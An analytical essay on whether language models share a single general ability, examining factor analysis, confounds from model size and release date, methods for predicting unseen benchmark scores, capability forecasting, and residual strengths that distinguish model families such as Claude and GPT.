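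### Different test batteries, nearly the same factor

Shalizi argues that factor analysis gives no evidence of a general intelligence, but does not conclude that one is impossible. The essay compares the method to a stopped watch that reads twelve o'clock whether or not it is noon.

The essay applies the same reasoning to the argument that g must be real because it is heritable. Height has a heritability of about 0.8 in developed countries, and blood levels of certain fats about 0.5. Adding the two gives a quantity that is heritable but means nothing. A similar argument about AI would have the same flaw. If several unrelated skills each improve with the amount of computing used in training, their sum will too, so a smooth relationship between computing and a general score doesn't show that the score measures one thing.

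A better defence of g is that different sets of tests seem to yield the same g. In *Just one g*, Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) found almost perfect agreement among the common factors from different batteries of tests, three years before Shalizi's essay said in a footnote that such factors "will not, except by sheer luck, agree".

Johnson and colleagues used results from 436 adults, many of them twins who had grown up apart, who spent a week taking psychological and medical tests. These included 42 mental tests in three batteries, which different groups of psychologists had built and which had no tasks in common. One battery emphasised verbal knowledge and reasoning from patterns, another relied more on shapes and non-verbal puzzles, and the third mostly used free answers instead of multiple choice. For each battery, the researchers fitted a separate set of narrow factors with a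 general factor above them. They then correlated the three general factors and found correlations of 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

Two weighted sums of the same positively correlated tests will nearly always agree, almost regardless of the weights, so a high figure from comparing different ways of analysing one battery shows little. Johnson and colleagues knew this, and their use of three batteries with different tasks avoids the problem. Their result also held when they loosened the assumptions about which tests belonged with which factor. *Still just 1 g*, a 2008 replication, used five batteries.

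This is good evidence against the idea that g merely reflects one psychologist's choice of tests, but it doesn't rule out Thomson's model. If every test draws a random 40 per cent of the same pool, two tests correlate at 0.4 whether they come from the same battery or from different ones. Tests within a battery are then no more closely related than tests across batteries, so the analysis estimates a perfect correlation between the batteries' general factors.

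To run the equivalent check for AI, an analyst would divide benchmarks into several sets with different designers and formats, such as written exams, long tasks with tools, and image problems. Each set should cover a range of subjects, as the human batteries did. The analyst would then estimate a general score for each model from each set separately and see how closely the scores agree across sets.

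Plain averages would make this check too easy to pass. If all benchmarks correlate at 0.73, the averages of two sets of eight will correlate at (8 × 0.73)/(1 + 7 × 0.73), or 0.96, because averaging removes most of what is specific to each benchmark. The analyst would need to estimate the correlation between the factors themselves, as Johnson and colleagues did.

Epoch AI's published figures give a rough answer. Dividing its median correlation between categories (0.68) by the median within categories (0.79) gives an estimated correlation of 0.86 between the factors for different subjects. That is high, but well below 0.99. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Epoch's categories separate mathematics from coding, while each human battery mixed many abilities.

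The models would also have to come from roughly the same period and span a range of designs. Otherwise the sets might agree just because newer models score higher than older ones on everything.

### What differs between models and what happens inside one

Even if every set of benchmarks produced the same factor, that factor would describe differences between models, which need not tell us how any one model works. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) makes this argument about people. Its opening example is the claim that Einstein could not have come up with E = mc² without extraordinary intelligence. The claim treats intelligence as a cause within one person, but the statistics behind intelligence tests come from comparing many people who each took the tests once.

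People who type faster than others often make fewer mistakes, because they have had more practice. But when one person tries to type faster than usual, they tend to make more mistakes. A factor that linked speed and accuracy across typists would therefore give the wrong forecast of what happens when one typist hurries.

Borsboom and colleagues illustrate the gap with an imaginary test-taker called John. Suppose the statistical model gives a probability of 0.7 that someone with John's intelligence will answer a certain question correctly. This could mean that John would answer correctly on 70 per cent of attempts if he could forget each attempt before the next. It could also mean that 70 per cent of people with John's intelligence always get the question right and the other 30 per cent always get it wrong. The two possibilities produce identical data when each person answers once. Moving from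 one to the other requires an extra assumption, which can't be tested in people because nobody can wipe John's memory between attempts.

Researchers can do something very close to this with language models by asking a model the same question a hundred times, each time in a fresh session. If ten models have the same general score, researchers can find out whether each answers a question correctly seven times in ten, or seven always succeed and three always fail. In the second case, the general score would give the right average for the group but would not show which models are reliable on that question.

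However, repeated runs would not reveal how a model produces its answers. Two models with the same general score might solve the same algebra problem differently, one by recalling a similar solution and the other by working through the steps. Skills that correlate strongly across models also might not change together within one model. For example, more thinking time might improve a model's mathematics but not its recall of facts.

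Borsboom and colleagues think that anyone who uses a factor model should treat the factor as something real, because otherwise there is little reason to assume that the scores depend on it. They accept that the factor may cause differences between people, but deny that a standard analysis shows it causing anything within a person. Weinberger later objected that a variable can only be a cause if it acts within individuals. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2015) credits this objection with clarifying the strong assumptions behind these models.

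This disagreement matters in practice for AI. Even if a higher general score is a good reason to expect one model to beat another, it might not be a reason to expect every change that raises one of a model's scores to raise the others.

### Model size as a common cause

Many of the differences between language models come from their developers' decisions. One of the most important is the model's size, usually measured by its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside it. In Burnell and colleagues' data, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the parameter count. In Ilić and Gignac's data, size accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the general factor.

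Kearns tested whether the dominant factor is mainly a stand-in for model size. The data came from version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of results for models that anyone can download. The results covered 4,395 models, from under one billion to over 140 billion parameters, on 19 sets of multiple-choice puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard. The puzzles include spotting sarcasm, following objects as people swap them, and identifying a shape from drawing instructions.

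Correlations between the sets averaged 0.64 but varied widely. Two sets that both involve recalling details from lists correlated at 0.93, while judging sentences about sport and solving a puzzle about liars correlated at only 0.11. Size alone accounted for 12 to 52 per cent of the variation in scores, depending on the set. After Kearns removed its effect, the largest eigenvalue fell by a fifth, from 11.70 to 9.34. An ordinary factor analysis gave one factor that accounted for 72 per cent of the variance the sets shared, and size accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in that factor.

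Kearns then built what the thesis calls a structured capabilities model. In it, size partly determines each of five capabilities, which determine the scores together with a separate error for each set of puzzles. An ordinary factor analysis also uses capabilities to explain the scores, but it doesn't explain the capabilities themselves. The model adjusts for guessing by converting each score s to ln((s − c)/(1 − s)), where c is the score expected from guessing. On a two-choice test, a score of 75 per cent becomes 0 because it is halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

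With this model, no factor dominates. The three largest account for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variance. Kearns interprets them as a simple skill that even small AI models have, a more demanding one that involves reasoning and common sense, and an ability to keep track of many steps, which is found mostly in the largest AI models. Kearns concludes that the single dominant factor was "illusory" and mostly reflected the size of the AI models.

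The results don't support quite so strong a conclusion. Kearns also fitted a version that adjusted for guessing but left size out, and its three largest factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 per cent, almost exactly the same as with size included. The change of scale therefore broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference. The five factors can also correlate with one another, so a general dimension could still lie behind them.

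Near the guessing level, the change of scale can turn small differences in luck into large differences in apparent skill. On a two-choice test, it converts scores of 51 and 52 per cent to −3.9 and −3.2, but a model that guesses on 250 questions will often score three percentage points above or below 50. In Zhu's data, an ordinary logit conversion made the first factor more dominant rather than less.

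In Kearns's analysis, adding size to the adjusted version of the model had mixed effects on how well it fitted the data. The comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect, fell slightly from 0.984 to 0.978, and a standard measure of error rose slightly from 0.062 to 0.068. But two measures that penalize complexity improved substantially, with the Akaike criterion falling from 222,038 to 218,743 and the Bayesian criterion from 222,703 to 219,439 (lower is better). All the versions fitted acceptably by the usual standards.

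Prediction is a more direct test. Kearns hid each of the 19 sets in turn and estimated every model's capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the 80 per cent of models that scored lowest on the hidden set to learn how those capabilities related to scores on it, and tested the predictions on the top 20 per cent. Kearns compared the structured model with ordinary principal components, which observational scaling laws use for forecasting, and with model size alone. The numbers below are average squared errors on the adjusted scale. The last column leaves out one set of puzzles, about working out when events could have happened, which all three methods predicted very badly.

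| What Kearns used to predict | Models used for fitting | Top 20% of models | Top 20%, without the timing puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 0.86 | 1.16 | 0.89 |
| Principal components | 0.91 | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Size alone | 1.70 | 3.56 | 2.35 |

The structured model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 sets, but the average difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64), and about 70 per cent of that difference came from the timing puzzles. The comparison with size is more informative. If the general factor were only a stand-in for size, size should predict about as well, but its errors were more than twice as large. Scores on other puzzles evidently contain a lot of useful information that the number of parameters doesn't.

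Size might also raise scores by increasing general ability, which makes it difficult to treat the two as rival explanations. Among schoolchildren of different ages, reading, arithmetic and shoe size all correlate. Removing the effect of age would rightly separate shoe size from arithmetic, but it would also remove much of the real improvement in children's thinking, and it would not show that reading and arithmetic are unrelated. Similarly, larger models might do better on everything because size increases one broad ability, or because it increases many separate ones. Removing the effect of size removes the evidence for both explanations. Kearns acknowledges that the study is purely observational and can't establish what causes the scores.

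### Release dates and the choice of models

Unrelated skills can correlate across models because they all improve over time. Suppose two skills each improve by one logit a year, and models released on the same day vary independently in each skill with a standard deviation of 1. If release dates are spread evenly over six years, the yearly improvement adds a variance of 6²/12, or 3, to each skill. The two skills then correlate at 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. With seventeen such skills, the first component would account for 76 per cent of the variance, about what we calculated from Epoch AI's median. If the models all came from a single year, the correlation would be only 0.08.

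Epoch AI suggests that improvement over time may explain some of the high correlations for benchmarks such as METR Time Horizons and FrontierMath, since current models do differ on them. To estimate this effect, Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* fitted a straight line over time to the scores of 19 models on each of five benchmarks. The share of variation explained by release date ranged from 47 per cent on a set of school arithmetic problems to 72 per cent on graduate-level science questions. After Krakauer removed these trends, the benchmarks still had an average correlation of 0.71, and the first component's share of the variation fell from 90 to 77 per cent.

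So dates explain part of the pattern, but probably not all of it. Removing a straight-line trend is a crude way to correct for date. If progress sped up when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering, scores on all the benchmarks would depart from their straight lines together, and some of the remaining correlation would still be due to time. Correcting for date also wouldn't remove the effect of size, since companies often release small and large models on the same day. Kearns removed the effect of size and Krakauer removed the effect of date, but neither removed both. Doing so is hard for the models that people most want to compare, because companies often keep the size of their leading models secret.

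Narrowing the range of models can cause the opposite error. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also divided models by period and compared them on four older benchmarks. The first component captured 92 per cent of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent among seven from the next six months, and 64 per cent among four released later. Krakauer interprets the decline as a sign that models are becoming more specialised.

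Four models are far too few to establish that, as the paper acknowledges. Newer models also score close to the maximum on several of these benchmarks, which leaves little variation to correlate. When Krakauer kept the earlier models in the sample and added the newer ones, the first component still captured 93 per cent of the variance. The strength of the general dimension can therefore depend on which older models are included with the recent ones.

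Choosing only the best performers has a similar effect. In Shalizi's random data, the first and fifth tests correlated at 0.24 across everyone, but at only 0.02 among people who scored above 120 on the first. The second and fifth tests correlated at almost exactly zero in the full group and −0.16 in the selected one. Lists of leading AI models are also selected. If a model can get onto the list by excelling at either coding or mathematics, models that excel at only one will be common there, and the two skills will look less connected than they are across all models.

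A better sample would include many models from the same few months, both weak and strong, with varied sizes and training methods. The period a sample covers matters for ordinary decisions as well as for theory. With the invented skills above, someone who used mathematics scores to pick the better coder of two models would be right about 77 per cent of the time if the models came from anywhere in the six years, but only about 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, if both came from the same year.

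## Tests that predict hidden scores and later models

A general score can fit known scores closely and still forecast badly, because allowing more numbers per model always makes the fit closer. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. A fit with twelve numbers for each model and twelve for each benchmark would also use 2,604 numbers. It could match nearly every score in the table, errors included, and still not help predict the missing ones. If the analyst hides some scores before fitting and then forecasts them, numbers that only fit noise make the forecasts worse, so adding more numbers no longer guarantees a better result.

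A single hidden score is the easiest to forecast, because the forecaster still has the model's other results and other models' results on the same benchmark. Forecasting scores on a benchmark that wasn't used to calculate the general score is harder, and forecasting the scores of a model released after all the others is harder still. A new kind of task is the hardest. The general score might still rank models on it, but it can't give a percentage, because the ECI formula also needs the benchmark's difficulty and slope, which nobody can estimate from scores until a few models have been tested on it.

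### Filling in a mostly empty table

The 2,604 scores fill only 23.3 per cent of the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos took them from developers' announcements, technical reports and leaderboards in May 2026. They kept one setting per model and one version of each benchmark, because near-copies would have made the hidden scores too easy to guess.

Their method, BenchPress, converts percentages to logits and rescales each benchmark so that its known scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then predicts a missing score as

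model's average + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

where u₁ and u₂ belong to the model, and v₁ and v₂ to the benchmark. BenchPress starts with random values of u, finds the values of v that fit the known scores best, then finds the best u for those v, and repeats. A small penalty on large values discourages it from fitting noise.

Suppose a model's known scores average one standard deviation above the mean, its u values are 0.5 and −0.4, and a benchmark's v values are 0.6 and 1. The model's predicted score is then 1 + (0.5 × 0.6) + (−0.4 × 1) = 0.9 standard deviations above that benchmark's mean. If the benchmark's logits have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.2, the predicted logit is 1.08, which corresponds to a score of 75 per cent.

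Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that two numbers, u₁ and u₂, largely determine a model's scores, but BenchPress also uses a third, the model's average. The average is a crude general score, which u₁ and u₂ correct.

In a test that hid a random half of each model's known scores, BenchPress predicted the hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points. Many errors were much larger, and the prediction intervals had to be about 27 points wide to contain 90 per cent of the hidden scores. BenchPress put two models in the right order on a benchmark 84 per cent of the time, or 92 per cent when their true scores differed by at least five points.

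GPT-5.5 did about as well, with a median error of 4.7 points, when Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave it the scores of five similar models with all the names removed. Its error fell to 3.5 points when they restored the names, perhaps because it had memorized some of the leaderboards.

### How much the second number adds

To choose the rank, Zeng and Papailiopoulos varied the number of factors in Soft-Impute, a simpler method of completing the table. Rank two gave the lowest error on hidden scores, with both raw percentages and logits. They show this comparison only in charts, but their printed results for other methods give a rough idea of how each extra factor affects the error. All the methods below use logits, and the errors are medians, as a percentage of the true score.

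| Method | Numbers per model | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's average | 0 | 15.6% |
| Model's average | 1 | 11.8% |
| Non-negative factorisation, one factor | 1 | 10.1% |
| Soft-Impute, two factors | 2 | 8.5% |
| BenchPress | 3 | 7.8% |

Using one number per model therefore gives between about half and 70 per cent of the total improvement, depending on the method. The rows also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using one number. Non-negative factorisation multiplies a model's number by a benchmark's weight and allows neither to be negative. The tuning procedure could choose one, two, three or five factors for this method, and it most often chose one, whichever scale the scores were on.

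The case for a second number is also weaker for new models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted a third of the scores of each of the 17 newest models from the other two-thirds and the scores of older models. Rank two still predicted best when scores were converted to logits, but ranks one, two and three did about equally well with raw percentages.

Zhu made a similar comparison by hiding a whole benchmark at a time. For each of the four benchmarks that imitate professional work, Zhu calculated general scores from the other eleven benchmarks and used them to predict scores on the hidden one. A plain average of the eleven accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81 per cent. Release date and model scale accounted for only 46 per cent. Compared with the average, the three factors reduced the typical error by about 9 per cent. This improvement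 was statistically clear with linear methods, but methods based on decision trees predicted better from the average.

However, these benchmarks were only partly hidden. Zhu fitted each regression to four-fifths of the models' scores on the target benchmark, then predicted the remaining fifth, and the other three professional benchmarks stayed visible. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four together would be a sharper test.

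BenchPress offers some evidence on that point. Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed every benchmark in the same category as the one they were predicting, so that mathematics scores, for example, had to be predicted from other subjects. They found no detectable change in error across 43 benchmarks. Removing the benchmarks that correlated most strongly with the target increased the error, whatever their subject. Scores in some subjects can evidently predict scores in others, as they would in both the deep and the contingent world that Burnham described.

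### Five scores from a new model

A tester with little money might run only a few benchmarks on a new model and predict the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the five most useful benchmarks and got GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro, ARC-AGI-1 and a competitive-programming rating from the website Codeforces. Predictions from those five had a median error of 3.93 points across the table, compared with 4.55 for a cheaper set.

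The median error of 3.93 understates the method's error for two reasons. The five benchmarks were chosen using the same table on which the error was measured, and each known score was counted as a perfect prediction. If every model had all five scores, 420 of the 2,604 errors would be zero by definition. The 3.93 would then be at about the 40th percentile of the errors on scores that BenchPress had to predict, so the median of those errors would be higher.

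A more realistic test used 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to GPT-5.1 that November. For each one, BenchPress used only scores from models released earlier and a few randomly chosen scores from the new model. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

Known scores again count as having zero error, which matters a lot for models with few results. Grok 3 Beta has only 21 scores, so revealing ten makes nearly half of its errors zero, and its median error falls to 0.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each have more than 60 scores. With ten known, their median errors were between 4.2 and 5.7 points, so the 2.57 figure is too low. Still, an error of about five points is good enough for deciding which expensive tests to run first.

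BenchPress's typical error varied about fortyfold from one model to another. It was largest for models that resemble nothing else in the table, and was also larger for weaker models, models that don't reason at length before answering, and models with few scores. Benchmarks were harder to predict when few models had taken them or when scores varied widely. Forecasts for the newest third of the models were also worse when BenchPress learned from the oldest third instead of the middle third.

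This looks like interpolation between similar models, which is useful but may stop working if developers change how they build them. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, assessed 11 methods for a related problem, estimating a model's benchmark score from a small subset of the questions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite them for the same limitation, that predictions are reliable only for models that perform like those used in the fit.

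### Observational scaling laws

The earlier *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) addressed the harder problem of forecasting strong models' performance from that of weak ones. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto applied PCA to scores on standard benchmarks and kept the first three components, the first of which captured about 80 per cent of the variance.

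Within a family of models that share a training recipe, these components rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, the total number of calculations used in training. Some families gain more capability than others from the same compute. The forecaster uses only weaker models to fit an S-shaped curve relating the components to scores on a harder task, then extends the curve to predict the scores of stronger models.

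Ho and colleagues used a single general score to measure how much three generations of Meta's LLaMA models improved with more compute. Ten times as much compute raised the score by 0.41 units in the first generation, 0.46 in LLaMA 2 and 0.28 in LLaMA 3.1. For comparison, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart on that scale. A forecaster who applied the LLaMA 2 figure to LLaMA 3.1 would have predicted a much larger gain than the one measured. However, each estimate rests on only four models, so the difference between generations may not be real.

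The link to compute has held up less well than the components. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, point out that developers of most leading models no longer disclose training compute. A forecaster also has to test some models from a new family before using the method to forecast the rest. Using an older family instead would miss improvements in algorithms and give forecasts that are too low.

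The components themselves have performed fairly well, both in Kearns's held-out test and in a comparison that Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran on their own table. In that comparison, an adaptation of the 2024 method had a median error of 5.9 points, against 4.6 for BenchPress. The 2024 method was at a disadvantage because it assumes a nearly complete table, and more than three-quarters of their table was empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos still consider the 2024 method better for predicting the scores of a model stronger than any in the table.

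### Rating what each question demands

All of these methods need some models' results on the target benchmark. ADeLe (annotated demand levels) avoids this requirement by rating the questions. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) score each question from 0 (negligible demand) to 5 and above on 18 scales for the kinds of thinking and knowledge it requires. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the first version of ADeLe contains 16,108 text questions from 20 benchmarks, for a total of 289,944 ratings.

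The ratings can be used to describe a model by a profile of its abilities. One question might require specialist knowledge at level 4 but reasoning only at level 1, and another might have those levels swapped. If models on average find the two equally hard, a general score gives any model the same chance on both. A profile can show that a particular model handles difficult reasoning but lacks the specialist knowledge, so it will probably fail the first question and pass the second.

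Zhou and colleagues use the ratings to train a separate predictor of whether a model will answer a question correctly. They report high predictive power even for tasks and benchmarks that the predictor has not seen. This is possible because someone can rate a new question before any model has tried it.

Success with 18 scales doesn't show that models have 18 separate abilities, because people chose the scales. Part of the advantage may come from knowing how hard each new question is. To find out what the profile adds, an analyst could build a second predictor from the same ratings but with only one ability score per model, then test both on a benchmark that wasn't used to fit either one. If the second predictor did nearly as well, most of the advantage would come from the ratings, not the profile.

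### Forecasting the general score, then the task

Next year's models have no scores yet, so forecasts of their results must start from something else, such as the release date. A forecaster can predict a benchmark score directly from the date, or predict a general score from the date and then use that to predict the benchmark score.

Pimpale and colleagues compared these options on 38 models and six benchmarks, fitting on older models and testing on newer ones. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points for frontier models, meaning those that no earlier or cheaper model had beaten. The Arena rating comes from Chatbot Arena.

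| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The most accurate method used the date to predict the first component, then used the component to predict the benchmark score. When Pimpale and colleagues instead calculated the component from a new model's actual scores on the other benchmarks, the second step alone had an error of 6.8 points, compared with 8.2 for both steps together. If the errors in the two steps are independent, their squares add, so the first step contributed about 4.6 points (4.6² + 6.8² ≈ 8.2²). This split is rough because the 6.8 covers all the newer models, not just the frontier. The test periods were short, some only two months, which left the general score little time to stray from its trend.

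The same reasoning works with the ECI. If the forecast of a model's general score is off by d points, and the model departs from the benchmark's curve by e logits, then

total error in logits = slope × d + e

Suppose d has a standard deviation of 5 ECI points and e has one of 0.5 logits. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so d contributes 0.21 × 5 = 1.05 logits, and the total standard deviation is √(1.05² + 0.5²) = 1.16 logits. A forecast of 50 per cent then has a typical range of 24 to 76 per cent. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so the total is 0.64 logits and the range is 35 to 65 per cent. Better forecasts of the general score would therefore help a lot with ARC-AGI, but knowing the model's particular strengths would help more with WeirdML.

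This calculation assumes that the two errors are unrelated, which is not always true. A new training method could raise general scores faster than the trend and raise mathematics scores by even more than the general score implies. Both errors would then make the forecast for a mathematics benchmark too low, and the total error would be their sum.

The tools a model is given are another source of error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 per cent of SWE-bench Verified with the simple tools that Pimpale and colleagues gave it, but 62 per cent with the best public set-up. For January 2026, they forecast scores of 54 per cent with simple tools and 87 per cent with the best ones. For RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, they expected models to match human experts around December 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

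### The Rosetta Stone projection after one year

Late in 2025, Ho and colleagues projected that the best general score would keep rising by 0.55 units a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. At that rate, it would reach about 4.4 units by October 2028. That date is still two years away, but the ECI shows how accurate the projection has been so far.

The paper's units first have to be converted to ECI points. GPT-5 scored 2.65 units and has an ECI of 150. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ECI at 130, and the paper includes two versions of that model, at 1.81 and 1.97 units. One unit therefore equals about 24 or 29 ECI points, depending on the version. Between GPT-5's release in August 2025 and November 2026, the best score should have risen by 0.69 units, to an ECI of about 166 or 170.

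Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 that November, raising the record by 24 points in fifteen months, when the trend implied 16 to 20. Without that model, the record would have been 169 and the projection almost exactly right. The conversion is approximate because Epoch AI has added benchmarks and changed its fitting method since the paper came out. Rapid progress continued as projected, though probably at a somewhat faster pace.

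When Ho and colleagues made their forecast as if it were September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, it was also slightly too low for the following year. They had also found that the rate of progress roughly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. If they had extended the faster rate instead of the longer-term average, they would have projected an ECI of about 171 or 175 for November 2026.

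The effect of a miss of four to eight ECI points depends on the task. A model forecast to score 50 per cent would score between 70 and 84 per cent on ARC-AGI and between 58 and 65 per cent on WeirdML, before accounting for the model's own strengths and weaknesses.

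## What remains after the general score is removed

When a model scores higher or lower on a test than its general score predicts, it may have been lucky or unlucky with the questions. It may also have a lasting strength or weakness that the general score leaves out. The residual, which is the gap between the actual and predicted scores, includes both, but only a lasting strength or weakness helps forecast the model's next result.

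### How often the weaker model wins

Suppose two models differ by half a standard deviation on the general score, and that this score correlates at R with results on some task. If we rescale the task's scores to have a variance of 1, the general score explains a share R² of that variance. The stronger model's expected lead on the task is then 0.5R. The rest of each model's result varies independently, so the gap between the two models has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − R²)). If the results are normally distributed, the weaker model wins with probability

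Φ(−0.5R/√(2(1 − R²)))

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x. When the general score explains 90 per cent of the variance, the expected lead is 0.47 and the standard deviation is 0.45, so the weaker model wins about 14 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent, the lead is 0.35, the standard deviation is 1, and the weaker model wins about 36 per cent of the time.

The table repeats the calculation for other gaps and shares. The 77 per cent comes from Zhu, whose plain average of eleven benchmarks explained that much of the variation on hidden professional-work benchmarks.

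| Variance the general score explains | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 42% | 14% | under 0.01% |
| 77% (professional-work benchmarks) | 45% | 26% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 47% | 36% | 8% |
| 20% | 49% | 43% | 24% |

Someone deciding whether to replace a three-year-old model can mostly ignore residuals, but they matter when choosing between this month's two leading models. Those models have close general scores, so residuals determine which does better in nearly half of comparisons, even on a task that the general score explains well.

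*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) reports that the model with the best average across six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard ranked 441st out of 4,576 on one of them, MATH, a set of competition problems. Hardy and colleagues re-ranked models on the same leaderboard by their estimated general factor. Of the models originally in the top 1 per cent, about 90 per cent stayed in the top tenth, but only one stayed in the top 1 per cent.

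Some of these reversals would disappear in a second test. In the 90 per cent case, if half of the unexplained variance comes from luck with the questions, the weaker model is truly better at the task only about 7 per cent of the time.

### Burnham's second component

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for lasting strengths in the data behind the ECI. He kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, and used each model's best score across reasoning settings. He converted the percentages to logits, then filled each empty cell with an average of the scores from the five most similar models, weighted by similarity. Finally, he ran a PCA on the completed table.

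The first component captured about half the variance, well below the 75 to 90 per cent in several other studies. This may be partly because Burnham left out the older benchmarks, on which models differ most by age, and included tests of vision and computer use. Every weight on the component was positive, and the larger ones were fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

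The second component had both positive and negative weights. These seven account for over 80 per cent of its total weight:

| Benchmark | What models do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated firm | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operate a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operate a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Build factories in a video game | 0.33 |
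| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Visual puzzles | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answer questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model scores high on this component if it does better on the first four benchmarks, relative to its general level, than on the last three. Burnham first described it as roughly "good at agentic tasks" (ones that take many steps and use tools), bad at vision and perhaps bad at mathematics. A colleague said, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, from the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest were all from OpenAI and included both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, so the component did not just measure overall strength.

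The description is less precise than it sounds. "Bad at mathematics" rests on FrontierMath Tier 4, since the weights for OTIS Mock AIME and the easier FrontierMath tiers were too small to make the list. OSWorld, which is on the positive side of the list, requires models to read screenshots, so a general weakness in vision should have hurt Claude there too.

Burnham counted this component as a bit of evidence for the contingent world because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models were unexceptional at advanced mathematics, where it had not made a similar investment. If developers could only raise one shared ability, their priorities would not affect their models' relative strengths. He thought developers' heavy spending on specialised training data was stronger evidence, though he noted that training on such data might also carry over well to other tasks.

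### Comparing components with random data

Burnham called the second component borderline because of parallel analysis, a test the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2017) explains the method. The analyst generates many tables of the same shape as the real one, either by filling them with unrelated random numbers or by shuffling each column of the real table separately, so that a row no longer holds a single model's scores. PCA still finds some large components in these tables because a few columns line up by chance. The analyst keeps the real first component if it is larger than, say, 95 per cent of the random first components, then compares the second component with the random second components, and so on, stopping at the first failure.

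Zhu reports that, in a table of 96 rows and 12 benchmarks, the first component had an eigenvalue of 9.53, above the threshold of 1.79 from random data. The second had an eigenvalue of 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. In Burnham's data, the first component was well above the threshold, the second was close to it, and the rest looked like noise.

A very strong first component can make this test too strict for the others, a problem Dobriban and Owen call shadowing. The random tables have the same total variance as the real one but no dominant component, so they have much more variance left for their second. Zhu's twelve eigenvalues add up to 12. The first is 9.53, which leaves 2.47 for the other eleven, and the second is 37 per cent of that remainder, or about 0.9. Random data with a total variance of 2.47 spread evenly over eleven components would rarely produce a component larger than about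 0.4.

Dobriban and Owen's remedy is to subtract the first component from the data and test what is left. Zhu's second component might pass such a test, but it might mostly reflect a single benchmark that correlates poorly with the others. In simulations, *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (2020) found shadowing only when the strong signal was more than four times as strong as the weak one.

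Components that fail parallel analysis can still improve predictions. Zhu's small improvement from using three factors with linear methods also appeared with two, four or five, and it extended to seven of the eight benchmarks that don't imitate professional work. Zhu points out that a component can be too small for parallel analysis to distinguish from noise and still produce a small but consistent gain in accuracy that is statistically clear. Zeng and Papailiopoulos got their best predictions with two factors.

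### What else could separate Claude from GPT

The way Burnham filled the gaps may have exaggerated differences between developers. Models from one company tend to have similar results, so the five nearest neighbours of a Claude model are probably often other Claude models. Filling in its missing scores from theirs would make the family look more uniform than the measurements support. Parallel analysis sets its threshold using random data with no scores filled in this way, so the threshold doesn't allow for this effect.

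Related models also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. The five Claude models at the top of the component probably share data, methods and staff, so they are closer to one observation of Anthropic's approach than to five independent ones.

Narrow technical limits could produce the same pattern even if models also share a strong general ability. VideoMME and VPCT both depend on how well a model processes images, so models from a developer with a weak image system would score badly on both, however well they reasoned.

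The component also can't show how much work on one skill improved another. Suppose a developer's work on coding raises a model's coding score by 2 logits and its mathematics score by 1, which is a lot of carry-over. A general score that averages the two rises by 1.5. Relative to that average, coding rises by half a logit and mathematics falls by half a logit, even though both improved. Burnham's result is therefore good evidence against the extreme view that models differ in only one ability, but weak evidence about how separate their abilities are.

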